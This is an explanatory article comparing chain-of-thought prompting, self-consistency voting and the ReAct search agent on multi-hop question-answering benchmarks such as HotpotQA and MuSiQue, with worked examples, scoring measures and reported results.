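# Chain-of-thought, ReAct and verify-and-edit on multi-hop questions: where each helps and how errors in intermediate steps spread

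## What is a multi-hop question, and how can a language model be asked one?

A multi-hop question is one that a reader can answer only by combining two or more facts, usually from different documents. Researchers in natural language processing use these questions to test whether a system can combine information, whereas an ordinary factual question needs only one matching sentence. Since 2022, much of this work has concerned large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Such a model can answer from what it learned in training or from text that someone supplies or a search returns. Chain-of-thought prompting, ReAct and verify-and-edit draw on these sources in different ways.

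Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, explain the difficulty with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster in a Dutch amusement park. Its maker, Mack Rides, is a German company, so the expected answer is Germany. (This assumes that a German company builds its rides in Germany.) Each step that needs one fact is a hop, and this question has two hops, finding who made Lost Gravity and finding where that maker is based. Mack Rides, which the question never mentions, is the bridge entity because the first hop finds it and the second hop uses it. A question whose later hop depends on the answer to an earlier one is a bridge question.

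*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) represents multi-hop questions as graphs. Each hop is a simpler question, and an arrow runs from one hop to another when the second relies on the answer to the first. The Lost Gravity question has two hops and one arrow. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" is a chain of three hops, whose answers are Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. The hops need not form a single line. Another question in the paper asks for the year when the establishment behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in the country where Horndean lies. A reader has to identify McDonald's and England separately, in either order, before looking up the year. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts hops by the texts a reader must consult rather than the steps of inference, though both counts give two for the Lost Gravity question.

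A comparison question names the things it compares, so it has no bridge entity. To answer "Which roller coaster opened first, Lost Gravity or Blue Fire?", a reader can look up the two opening dates (2016 and 2009) independently and then compare them. A question can also combine the two types. To answer "Which film has the older director, *La La Land* or *Tenet*?", a reader must identify both directors, who are the bridge entities, then look up their birth dates and compare them.

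### Why one search tends to miss the second fact

The obvious way to help a model with the Lost Gravity question is to use the question as a search query and give the model the passages that a search component, called a retriever, returns. Many retrievers rank passages by the words they share with the query and give more weight to rare words. The rare words here are "Lost Gravity", so the page about the ride comes up first. That page includes the maker's name, but it also places the ride in the Netherlands, so a model that reads no further may wrongly give the Netherlands as its answer.

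The second fact is in a passage about Mack Rides. An introduction to that company would describe a German firm in Waldkirch that designs and builds amusement rides, and would share almost no words with the question. A retriever that compares meanings may not do better, since a passage about any other roller coaster builder fits the question about as well. Khot and colleagues attribute the problem to the order of the hops, because the right query for the second hop contains the words "Mack Rides" and nobody can write that query before completing the first hop.

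Early evidence for this came from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the terms "bridge entity" and "comparison question" in their present sense. Yang and colleagues tested a question-answering system of the time in two settings, giving it ten paragraphs per question in each. In the first, the ten included the two paragraphs it needed. In the second, they were the top results of a single search through more than five million Wikipedia paragraphs. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 43.4% to 19.8% for bridge questions, but only from 48.6% to 43.9% for comparison questions. The amount of text cannot explain the drop, since it was the same in both settings. Yang and colleagues attributed the difference between question types to the fact that comparison questions usually contain the names of both things to look up.

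### Three settings for the same question

What a score on a multi-hop question measures depends heavily on what the model has in front of it.

In the closed-book setting, the model receives only the question, so it must have learned both facts in training and be able to connect them. A model whose training text ends before Lost Gravity became public knowledge can't work out the answer to the question about that ride, however well it reasons. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack either fact, or know both and fail to connect them.

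When the experimenter supplies the passages, the model relies much less on memory and does not need to search. It receives the gold passages, which are labelled in the dataset as needed for the answer, along with others that resemble them. Yang and colleagues mix two gold paragraphs with eight distractors, which they find by searching Wikipedia with the question. The model must then pick out the right two and link them. Researchers still use this setting. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own answers to simpler questions, the model answers each question directly from the paragraphs supplied with it.

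Open search is the most demanding of the three. The system receives only the question and access to a collection of documents, and it has to find the evidence, recognise it and reason from it. It can make an error at any of these steps. Collection sizes vary widely between experiments. Khot and colleagues searched about 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs for one dataset, but for two others they built collections of 430,225 and 139,416 paragraphs by pooling the bundles that came with the questions. A smaller collection contains fewer wrong paragraphs to retrieve, but pools like these also include many that were chosen because they resemble the right ones.

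A single experiment can mix settings. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave their model questions without passages under every method they compared. Some methods let the model consult Wikipedia and others had it rely on memory, so the comparison is partly between open search and closed-book answering.

### The three datasets

Nearly all the experiments take their questions from three datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) still treats them as the standard benchmarks.

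HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions, nearly all with two hops. Yang and colleagues showed pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs to crowd workers, who wrote questions that required both and marked the sentences that supported the answer. The dataset does not record intermediate answers. For the Lost Gravity question, it would include the answer "Germany" and the supporting sentences, but not the first hop's answer, Mack Rides. In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues classed 42 as chains through a bridge entity and 27 as comparisons. Another 15 required identifying an entity that meets several conditions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra".

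Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA by filling templates with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Wikidata is a database that stores facts as triples, such as (*La La Land*, distributor, Summit Entertainment). Most questions have two hops, and those that combine a bridge with a comparison have four. Each question comes with the triples that lead to its answer, including the intermediate entities. In some questions, the bridge is especially hard to spot. Answering "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" requires first identifying Lincoln's mother, although the question seems to ask for a single fact. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on low-cost multi-hop inference, points out that the wording of such a question gives no hint of her.

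MuSiQue is smaller, with 24,814 answerable questions, and has the most varied structure, with two, three or four hops. Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined pairs in which the answer to one question was a named entity mentioned in the other. Crowd workers then rewrote each combination as one natural question. Every question comes with its sub-questions, their answers, a supporting paragraph for each hop and a set of 20 paragraphs. Researchers report many of their results on the development set, which has 2,417 questions, of which 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

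MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA annotate intermediate answers, so a researcher studying how errors spread can check whether a system found the right bridge entity before it went wrong. HotpotQA lacks these annotations, so the researcher needs a person to read the system's reasoning, or an indirect sign such as whether the retriever returned both gold passages. All three datasets contain some questions that a system can answer without making every hop.

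### How researchers score an answer

Two of the usual measures come from *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of reading questions about single passages. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer after a program removes punctuation and articles. The usual programs also ignore capitalization. For the Lost Gravity question, "Germany." would count as correct, but "Waldkirch, Germany" would count as wrong, although it is true and more informative.

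F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For the answer "Waldkirch, Germany" against the reference "Germany":

precision = 1/2, recall = 1/1

F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 2/3, or about 0.67

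The score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Counting matching words is a rough way to measure correctness, and on multi-hop questions it can give a wrong answer a high score. Ho and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The right answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", and the bridge entity is his son, the 6th Earl, who had the same name. A model that stops one hop short and answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter" matches five of the six words, so it gets an F1 of 0.83 but an exact match score of 0.

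More recent studies often use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Mo and colleagues chose one so that "Nolan" could count as correct where the reference has "Christopher Nolan". *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this practice on these datasets. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers from eight models to questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two other datasets. The average correlation with their verdicts, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1, 0.65 for the weakest of three LLM judges and 0.85 for the best, so the choice of judge matters too. They left out yes-or-no questions, which exact match handles well, so the judges' advantage over a whole dataset is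 probably somewhat smaller.

The choice of measure can affect scores more than any other difference between two experiments. In the same study, the model Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% on HotpotQA by exact match and 84.6% according to the best judge.

### Prompts, and the three methods in brief

Most of the experiments from 2022 and 2023 used few-shot prompting, in which the experimenter places a few solved examples above the new question and the model continues the pattern without further training. Yao and colleagues wrote six examples for HotpotQA and found that adding more did not help. Khot and colleagues, whose examples include the Lost Gravity question, wrote twenty for each dataset and used up to fifteen at a time.

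The examples in the prompt determine the form of the answer. In direct answering, which some papers call standard prompting, each example goes straight from the question to the answer, so the model replies only "Germany". If the examples contain reasoning, the model writes reasoning too, and a fixed closing phrase such as "So the answer is" lets a program find the part to score. Yao and colleagues made their direct-answering and chain-of-thought prompts by deleting parts of their ReAct examples. The prompts therefore contained the same questions and differed only in what came between question and answer, which makes the scores easier to compare.

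With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes from memory that Mack Rides made Lost Gravity and is a German company, then answers "Germany". With ReAct, the model writes that it needs to find the maker, searches for Lost Gravity, reads the name Mack Rides in the result, searches for that company, and then answers. *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) has the model first write several chains of thought. If no answer wins a majority, the model takes a chain with the most common answer and turns each sentence into a checking question, such as "Who made Lost Gravity?". It rewrites each sentence using the text that a search returns, then answers the original question again.

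## How much does chain-of-thought help on multi-hop questions, and why is the gain often small?

Chain-of-thought prompting is the simplest of the three methods because it changes only the prompt. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and it soon became the standard way to get a language model to work through arithmetic and logic problems. It helps less consistently on multi-hop questions. On the three standard datasets, the results below range from an average loss of about one point across 14 models to a gain of more than eleven points for a single model.

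### How the prompt and the vote work

One example in Zhao and colleagues' HotpotQA prompt asks for the population of the city near the studios of Alberta Ferretti, an Italian fashion designer. In the direct-answering version, the answer is just the number 146,606. The chain-of-thought version uses "First" to introduce the fact that the studios are near Rimini and "Second" to introduce Rimini's population, then closes with "The answer is 146,606." Experimenters can also leave out the examples and just instruct the model to think step by step, which researchers call zero-shot prompting.

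Chain-of-thought should help because each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that answers directly has to get from the studio to Rimini, and from Rimini to its population, without writing down the intermediate step. Once it has written "Rimini", it only has to answer a one-fact question about the city's population.

In symbols, let x be the thing the question names, f the first hop and g the second. For the question about Lost Gravity, x is the ride, f(x) is Mack Rides and g(f(x)) is Germany.

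direct answering: x → g(f(x))

chain-of-thought: x → z = f(x), then z → g(z)

The model writes the bridge entity, z, before it starts on the second hop. This makes two facts that the model already has easier to combine, but it doesn't supply a fact that the model lacks.

A model can write many different chains for one question. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable next token, so it writes the same chain every time. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model draw its tokens at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how often the less probable ones appear. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains per question at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common answer, which is the answer a with the largest count

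votes(a) = number of chains i whose answer aᵢ equals a

Suppose that 21 chains about Lost Gravity ended in "Germany" nine times, in "the Netherlands" seven times and in five other countries once each. Germany would win the vote, although fewer than half of the chains reached it. Voting helps when mistaken chains scatter over many answers while sound ones agree, but not when most chains make the same mistake, such as giving the country where the ride stands. Zhao and colleagues weighted each chain's vote by the probability that the model assigned to the chain. Either way, 21 chains require about 21 times as much text as one.

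### The gains side by side

Four studies compare direct answering with chain-of-thought on these datasets. Yao et al. and Zhao et al. asked their questions closed-book, while Ye and Durrett (*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, 2022) supplied the passages. Sprague, Yin et al. (*To CoT or Not to CoT?*, 2024) ran 14 models on MuSiQue as part of a much wider comparison.

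| Study | Model | Questions and setting | Direct (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Self-consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2022 | PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, closed-book | 28.7 | 29.4 | 33.4 (21 chains) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | text-davinci-003 | HotpotQA, adversarial subset, closed-book | 23.1 | 31.8 | 31.2 (5 chains) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | text-davinci-003 | 2WikiMultiHopQA, sample of 1,000, closed-book | 16.9 | 28.4 | 27.7 (5 chains) |
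| Ye and Durrett, 2022 | OPT-175B | HotpotQA, adversarial subset, passages supplied | 49.7 | 52.6 | – |
| Ye and Durrett, 2022 | GPT-3 (davinci) | same | 49.1 | 54.1 | – |
| Ye and Durrett, 2022 | text-davinci-001 | same | 53.2 | 58.2 | – |
| Ye and Durrett, 2022 | text-davinci-002 | same | 77.7 | 82.4 | – |
| Sprague and colleagues, 2024 | mean of 14 models | MuSiQue, LLM judge | 63.5 | 62.4 | – |

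The closed-book scores measure exact match. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gained only 0.7 points from writing its reasoning. The small gain does not seem specific to one prompt, since Yao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues with nearly the same three scores (27.1, 28.9 and 33.8).

The gain from chain-of-thought is not always small, even when the model answers from memory. In Zhao and colleagues' study, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gained 8.7 points on HotpotQA and 11.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their study differs from Yao and colleagues' in too many ways to say why. They used a model trained to follow instructions, a selected subset of HotpotQA questions, and a different prompt. Only one of the six examples in Yao and colleagues' prompt writes out a bridge entity. Another states a single fact, and in the remaining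 four the question already names both things to look up. At least four of Zhao and colleagues' six examples are bridge questions, so their prompt gave the model more examples of finding a bridge entity, the step that ought to matter. Neither group tested the other's prompt.

Voting added 4.0 points for PaLM but nothing for text-davinci-003, whose scores fell by 0.6 and 0.7 points. Those drops are too small to mean anything. The HotpotQA subset has 250 questions, and the standard error of a score near 30% on that many is

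√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

On 1,000 questions it is still about 1.4 points. Five chains may be too few for the vote to separate a common right answer from a common wrong one.

### When the passages are in the prompt

Ye and Durrett gave the model the facts it needed for each HotpotQA question, so it did not have to recall them. The model received two gold paragraphs, cut down to the relevant sentences, and two adversarial paragraphs, which closely imitate the gold ones but use different names and facts. They ran text-davinci-001 on 1,000 questions, then sampled 125 that it had answered correctly and 125 that it had not. A direct-answering score near 50% for that model therefore reflects how the questions were selected. Zhao and colleagues later reused these questions without the paragraphs, so "adversarial" in their experiment describes only where the questions came from.

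All four models did better when they wrote an explanation before the answer, by 2.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.7 points in the order of the table. (The paper's running text gives 56.8 and 59.4 for text-davinci-001, but its table of results lists those figures under a different dataset.) Ye and Durrett repeated each test with three to five random sets of prompt examples, and the standard deviation between sets was 2.3 to 6.5 points. A single gain of this size could come from a lucky choice of examples, but gains in all four models are better evidence that explanations help.

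They also had the models answer first and explain afterwards. Every model then scored 0.4 to 6.4 points below direct answering. This supports the idea that writing the bridge entity before the answer accounts for part of the gain, because text that comes after an answer can't affect it.

Their artificial dataset gave more mixed results. Its minimal bridge questions give the model facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then ask who hangs out with a student. Writing the two relevant facts before answering raised text-davinci-002 from 72.0% to 86.9% and text-davinci-001 from 54.8% to 58.5%, but GPT-3 fell from 49.5% to 47.1% and OPT from 40.5% to 29.6%. On a third dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, explaining first helped text-davinci-002 and hurt the other three. Ye and Durrett could not explain why text-davinci-002 was different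 because OpenAI had not described how it differed from its predecessor.

The explanations were often wrong. Ye and Durrett called an explanation factual if it agreed with the supplied text and consistent if a reader would draw the model's answer from it. One question asks how many chapters the manga artist Yōko Shōji's best-known series has. The gold text gives 24 volumes, and an adversarial paragraph about an invented series gives 64. The model wrote that Shōji's series has 64 chapters and answered 64, which is consistent but not factual. Another explanation was factual but did not support the answer. The model correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

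Ye and Durrett checked text-davinci-001's HotpotQA explanations by hand. When the explanation came before the answer, 91.2% of explanations were consistent with the answer but only 79.6% were factual, so a reader who checks only whether the reasoning leads to the answer will accept many false explanations. On the artificial questions, fewer explanations were consistent (64.8%) than factual (72.8%). Factuality was also a better guide to whether the answer was right, agreeing with correctness on 80.0% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 68.4% for consistency. Ye and Durrett used this to train a calibrator, a small program that adjusts the model's confidence using signs such as how much the explanation overlaps with the supplied text. It improved results on all three datasets.

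### The wider comparison

Sprague and colleagues examined which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought. Among the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, they found 110 that compared it with direct answering on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all the other categories, including multi-hop question answering, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count this as a success, because a written chain uses far more computation than a direct answer. They left out self-consistency and search tools, so the figures describe a single chain written without outside help.

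They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets, with zero-shot prompts and greedy decoding. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. Six of the 14 models did better with chain-of-thought and eight did worse. The largest gain was 4.0 points, for Llama 2 7B, and the largest loss was 12.7 points, for Qwen 2 72B. The mean loss across all 14 models was 1.2 points, but it shrinks to 0.3 without Qwen 2 72B, so the result is better described as no overall gain than as a loss. Formatting accounts for part of the remaining loss. Llama 3.1 8B's recorded loss was only 2.1 points, and the program that extracts answers found none in 8.3% of its chains, though it found one in every direct answer.

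Sprague and colleagues' models were probably given MuSiQue's paragraphs along with the questions. Llama 2 7B, a small model, scored 36.1% with direct answers, twice what text-davinci-003 scored from memory on the mostly two-hop questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA. An LLM judge is more lenient than exact match, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the models did have the paragraphs, the MuSiQue result belongs with Ye and Durrett's and is weak evidence about closed-book questions.

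StrategyQA, another dataset in the same study, gives a better indication for closed-book questions. It consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that need several unstated steps. Chain-of-thought raised the mean score over the 14 models from 68.7% to 73.0%. Three models scored lower with it, including GPT-4o, which had the highest score without it.

### Facts that the model does not have

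Closed-book gains may be small partly because writing out steps cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Yao and colleagues read a sample of PaLM's failed chains and attributed 56% of the failures to invented facts or reasoning.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, give a clearer count of how often models fail multi-hop questions and also get the underlying facts wrong. They tested two models on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with two to four hops, asking each multi-hop question and the single-fact questions it depends on. GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, failed 860 two-hop questions, and for 562 of these (65%) it also got at least one single fact wrong. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, failed 721, and got at least one single fact wrong for 301 of them (42%). Writing down the steps helps little when a fact is missing. In the Omanic experiments, chain-of-thought also helped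 less when single facts were missing.

Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, though. PaLM gained 4.0 points when Yao and colleagues took a vote over 21 of its chains, which adds no new information. On some questions, then, the model must have had the facts but recalled them in only some of its chains. Missing facts also can't explain why the gains were still modest when the passages containing both facts were supplied with the question.

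### Steps that need little computation

Sprague and colleagues offer another explanation, which rests on a distinction between planning a solution and carrying it out. They tested it on mathematics and logic. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.1% when it answered directly. It scored 19.6% when it first wrote a plan in the form of a short computer program and then gave the answer straight away. When it wrote the plan and then worked through it step by step, it scored 78.7%. Having a plan made no difference, and almost all of the gain came from doing the arithmetic in writing. (Running the program on a computer gave 80.3%, and with larger numbers in the problems the computer was far ahead.)

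A two-hop question requires little of this kind of work. The plan for the Ferretti question is to find the city and then its population, and carrying it out means looking up two facts, with no running total to track. Sprague and colleagues make the same point about StrategyQA, whose questions have several steps, each easy to carry out. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, they found that as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

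The explanation that looking up two facts is easy fits the results with passages supplied, where each hop amounts to finding a sentence. It fits the closed-book results less well, because text-davinci-003 gained 8.7 and 11.5 points there from writing the facts down. Connecting two facts through a bridge entity seems to be harder from memory than from supplied text.

### Composing two facts silently

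Chain-of-thought would also have little to add if the model could already combine the two facts without writing anything. Ofir Press and colleagues measured this in 2022 and found that models often could not. They called the shortfall the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, restate it for newer models as the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers each hop correctly on its own:

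gap = (both hops right, combined question wrong) ÷ (both hops right)

A gap of 0% would mean that a model that has both facts can always combine them. Liu and colleagues' counts give the gap for two models. Llama 3 8B answered both single-fact questions correctly for 1,029 two-hop questions but got 420 of the combined questions wrong, which works out to a gap of 41%. For three and four hops, the gap was 59%. The older GPT-J-6B had gaps of 56%, 73% and 81% for two, three and four hops.

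Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a wider range of models with a prompt that contains only ten example pairs, such as book titles with their authors' birth years, and an eleventh for the model to complete. They averaged the gap over four tasks, of which two are factual, one is arithmetic, and one asks for the Spanish word for a word's opposite. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). Most of that drop came among the smaller models, and the 405-billion-parameter model did no better than the one with 70 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, the gap fell from 74% to 49%. Larger models more often combine facts without writing out the steps, but they still fail often enough to leave plenty of room for chain-of-thought to help.

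When a model answers correctly without writing steps, it may not have gone through the bridge entity. These models process text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the internal representation from the one below. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a technique that translates those representations into words. When a model had to give the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. But they found no trace of the director when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, even where the year was correct. Models apparently solve some tasks directly, in this case by going straight from the film to the year. The presence of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would mean a perfect relationship).

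Liu and colleagues found that on four-hop questions, the final answer often became readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, another departure from hop-by-hop order. They suggest that the model first recalls a broad set of related facts and only later picks one. They did not see this on two-hop questions, where the usual order held.

Other researchers train small models from scratch so that they can control exactly what is in the training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on a large set of invented facts and on some two-hop questions built from part of that set, then tested it on new combinations of facts. The model eventually answered every new question correctly when both facts had been used in the two-hop training questions. Later in training, it also improved on questions where only the second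 fact had been used that way. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model stayed near chance, although it could state that fact correctly.

Their analysis suggests that the problem is the order of the layers. The lower layers work out the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to apply the second fact to it. But when the model learned that fact in isolation, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only passed it on. The model therefore retrieves the second fact in layers it has already gone through by the time the bridge entity is ready. When Zhang and colleagues ran the internal representation through the same layers a second time, the model succeeded on all four types of question. Writing down the bridge entity should have much the same effect, because the model then reads it as input, starting from the lowest layer. If this account also holds for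 large models, it explains why a written chain can help a model that has learned both facts.

Models can learn to answer multi-hop questions without written steps, but each added hop requires much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small model on facts about 500 invented people connected by 20 kinds of relation, such as "teacher" and "instructor". Two-hop questions took about 20,000 training questions to learn, three-hop questions took 200,000 and four-hop questions took 2 million. The number of layers needed also rose with each hop. More data was needed because the number of possible combinations of relations grows from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When the researchers fixed the first two relations, the model learned four-hop questions from only 20,000 examples. Training on easier questions first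 reduced the extra data needed but did not eliminate it. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain that many examples of most four-hop combinations, so accuracy should fall faster without written steps than with them as the number of hops grows.

Combining facts without writing out the steps can be hard even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of text. One test gave a model three people's birth years and three statements that each linked another person to one of the three, such as that Bob and Ann share a birth year. The model then had to complete a sentence with Bob's year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter models of the standard design reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when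 500 tokens of unrelated text came with the facts.

This is hard to reconcile with Llama 3.1 8B's score of 64.7% on MuSiQue without writing any steps. Allen-Zhu tested base models, which had not been trained further to act as assistants, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on roughly fifteen times as much text. Allen-Zhu's questions also require a model to make both hops to do better than guess among three years, whereas some questions in the standard datasets contain shortcuts that let a model skip one. A high MuSiQue score without written steps is therefore weak evidence that a model combined the facts internally.

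On this evidence, silent composition is at best a partial explanation for the small gains. It may explain why strong models such as GPT-4o gain nothing on StrategyQA. It can't explain why PaLM gained only 0.7 points unless PaLM was unusually good at combining facts, which is unlikely given the gaps in later models. Missing or unreliable recall is a better explanation for PaLM's result.

### Models that reason without being asked

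Many newer models write out their reasoning by default; Sprague and colleagues mention ChatGPT and Llama 3.1. If such a model is tested on a plain question and on the same question plus "think step by step", it may reason in both cases, which would make the measured gain close to zero however much the reasoning helps. Default reasoning does not explain the MuSiQue result, because Sprague and colleagues told the models to answer immediately in the direct condition. They also checked where the answers began on most of their datasets, and direct answers started within the first 60 characters. Other experiments need the same check before their gains can be interpreted as the effect of reasoning.

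The point matters more for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The wording of the prompt makes little difference to whether they reason, so the useful comparison is between reasoning and no reasoning. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation on their four tasks, allowing 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question. The compositionality gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% for V3 and 31% for R1, the reasoning model.

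Those differences measure only imprecisely what written reasoning adds, because the models in each pair differ in more than whether they reason, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o4-mini. Switching the reasoning on and off in a single model would be a cleaner test. It is harder to explain why R1 still failed on nearly a third of the items whose separate hops it had answered correctly, since 2,000 tokens gave it ample room to write down an author's name before giving a birth year. Some of these failures may come from the bare format, in which the model has to infer the task from ten examples.

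## How does ReAct work, and why did it not beat chain-of-thought on HotpotQA?

Chain-of-thought can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and PaLM often made one up instead. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets the model look up facts while it reasons. When Yao and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, almost none of its wrong answers involved invented facts, but it still scored two points lower than chain-of-thought.

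### Thoughts as actions

Yao and colleagues describe ReAct in terms of an agent, a program that repeatedly takes an action in some environment and receives an observation in return. On HotpotQA the environment is Wikipedia, a typical action is a search, and the observation is the text that comes back. At step t, the agent's context consists of all the observations (o) and actions (a) so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

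A policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. Ordinarily the set of possible actions, A, contains only moves in the environment. ReAct adds L, the set of everything that the model could write in ordinary language:

Â = A ∪ L

An action from L is a thought. It leaves the environment as it was and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the context:

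cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

For the Lost Gravity question, writing "I need to find where Mack Rides is based" changes nothing on Wikipedia, but it makes the model much more likely to search for Mack Rides next. Thoughts help for the same reason a chain of thought does, but the context now also contains text from outside the model.

The model that chooses the actions here is PaLM-540B, with no further training. A separate program reads what the model writes, carries out each action and pastes the result into the context. The program has to stop the model after each action, or the model will continue the pattern and write the search result itself. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a ReAct system in which Llama 3 models kept writing past the word "Observation", while Mixtral stopped correctly.

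### The search tool and the prompt

The HotpotQA version has three actions. Search takes the name of an entity and returns the first five sentences of its Wikipedia page or, if there is no such page, up to five similar titles. Lookup takes a string and returns the next sentence on the current page that contains it, like Ctrl+F in a browser. Finish submits an answer and ends the run.

This tool is much weaker than a modern retriever, which compares a query with the text of every passage. Yao and colleagues chose it to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to make the model work out what to search for. It works well for the Lost Gravity question, where each search needs only a name, but poorly when a question starts from a description, such as an organisation located in the Bronx.

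The ReAct prompt contains six randomly chosen training questions, each with a full solution written by hand. The thoughts in these solutions split a question into parts, pull a fact out of a page, compare two dates or suggest a different search. Each run could take up to seven steps, each made up of a thought, an action and an observation. A higher limit would not have helped, since only 0.84% of the runs that reached a correct answer took seven steps.

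The first example question asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The Colorado orogeny was an episode of mountain building.

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area that its eastern sector reaches, then the elevation of that area | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | A short description that doesn't mention an eastern sector |
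| 2 | The eastern sector is still missing, so look for it on the page | Look up "eastern sector" | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search for "High Plains" | The name can mean either of two land regions |
| 4 | Search for the region in the United States instead | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
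| 5 | This range is the answer | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | – |

The High Plains are the bridge entity, and the model could not have searched for them before step 2. At step 3 the search returns a page that only lists two meanings, and the model picks the American one in its next thought. In another example, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page under that exact title, but the suggestions include the film of that name that the question is about. Both recoveries take a single step. None of the six examples contains a search that returns no suggestions, so the model has no pattern to follow when that happens.

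### The scores

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a set of claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. One of them, Act, is ReAct with the thoughts deleted from the examples, so the model only searches and answers.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.7 | 57.1 |
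| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, with self-consistency as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat Act on both datasets, so the thoughts made the searches more useful. But ReAct also scored below direct answering on HotpotQA, even though it gave PaLM access to Wikipedia.

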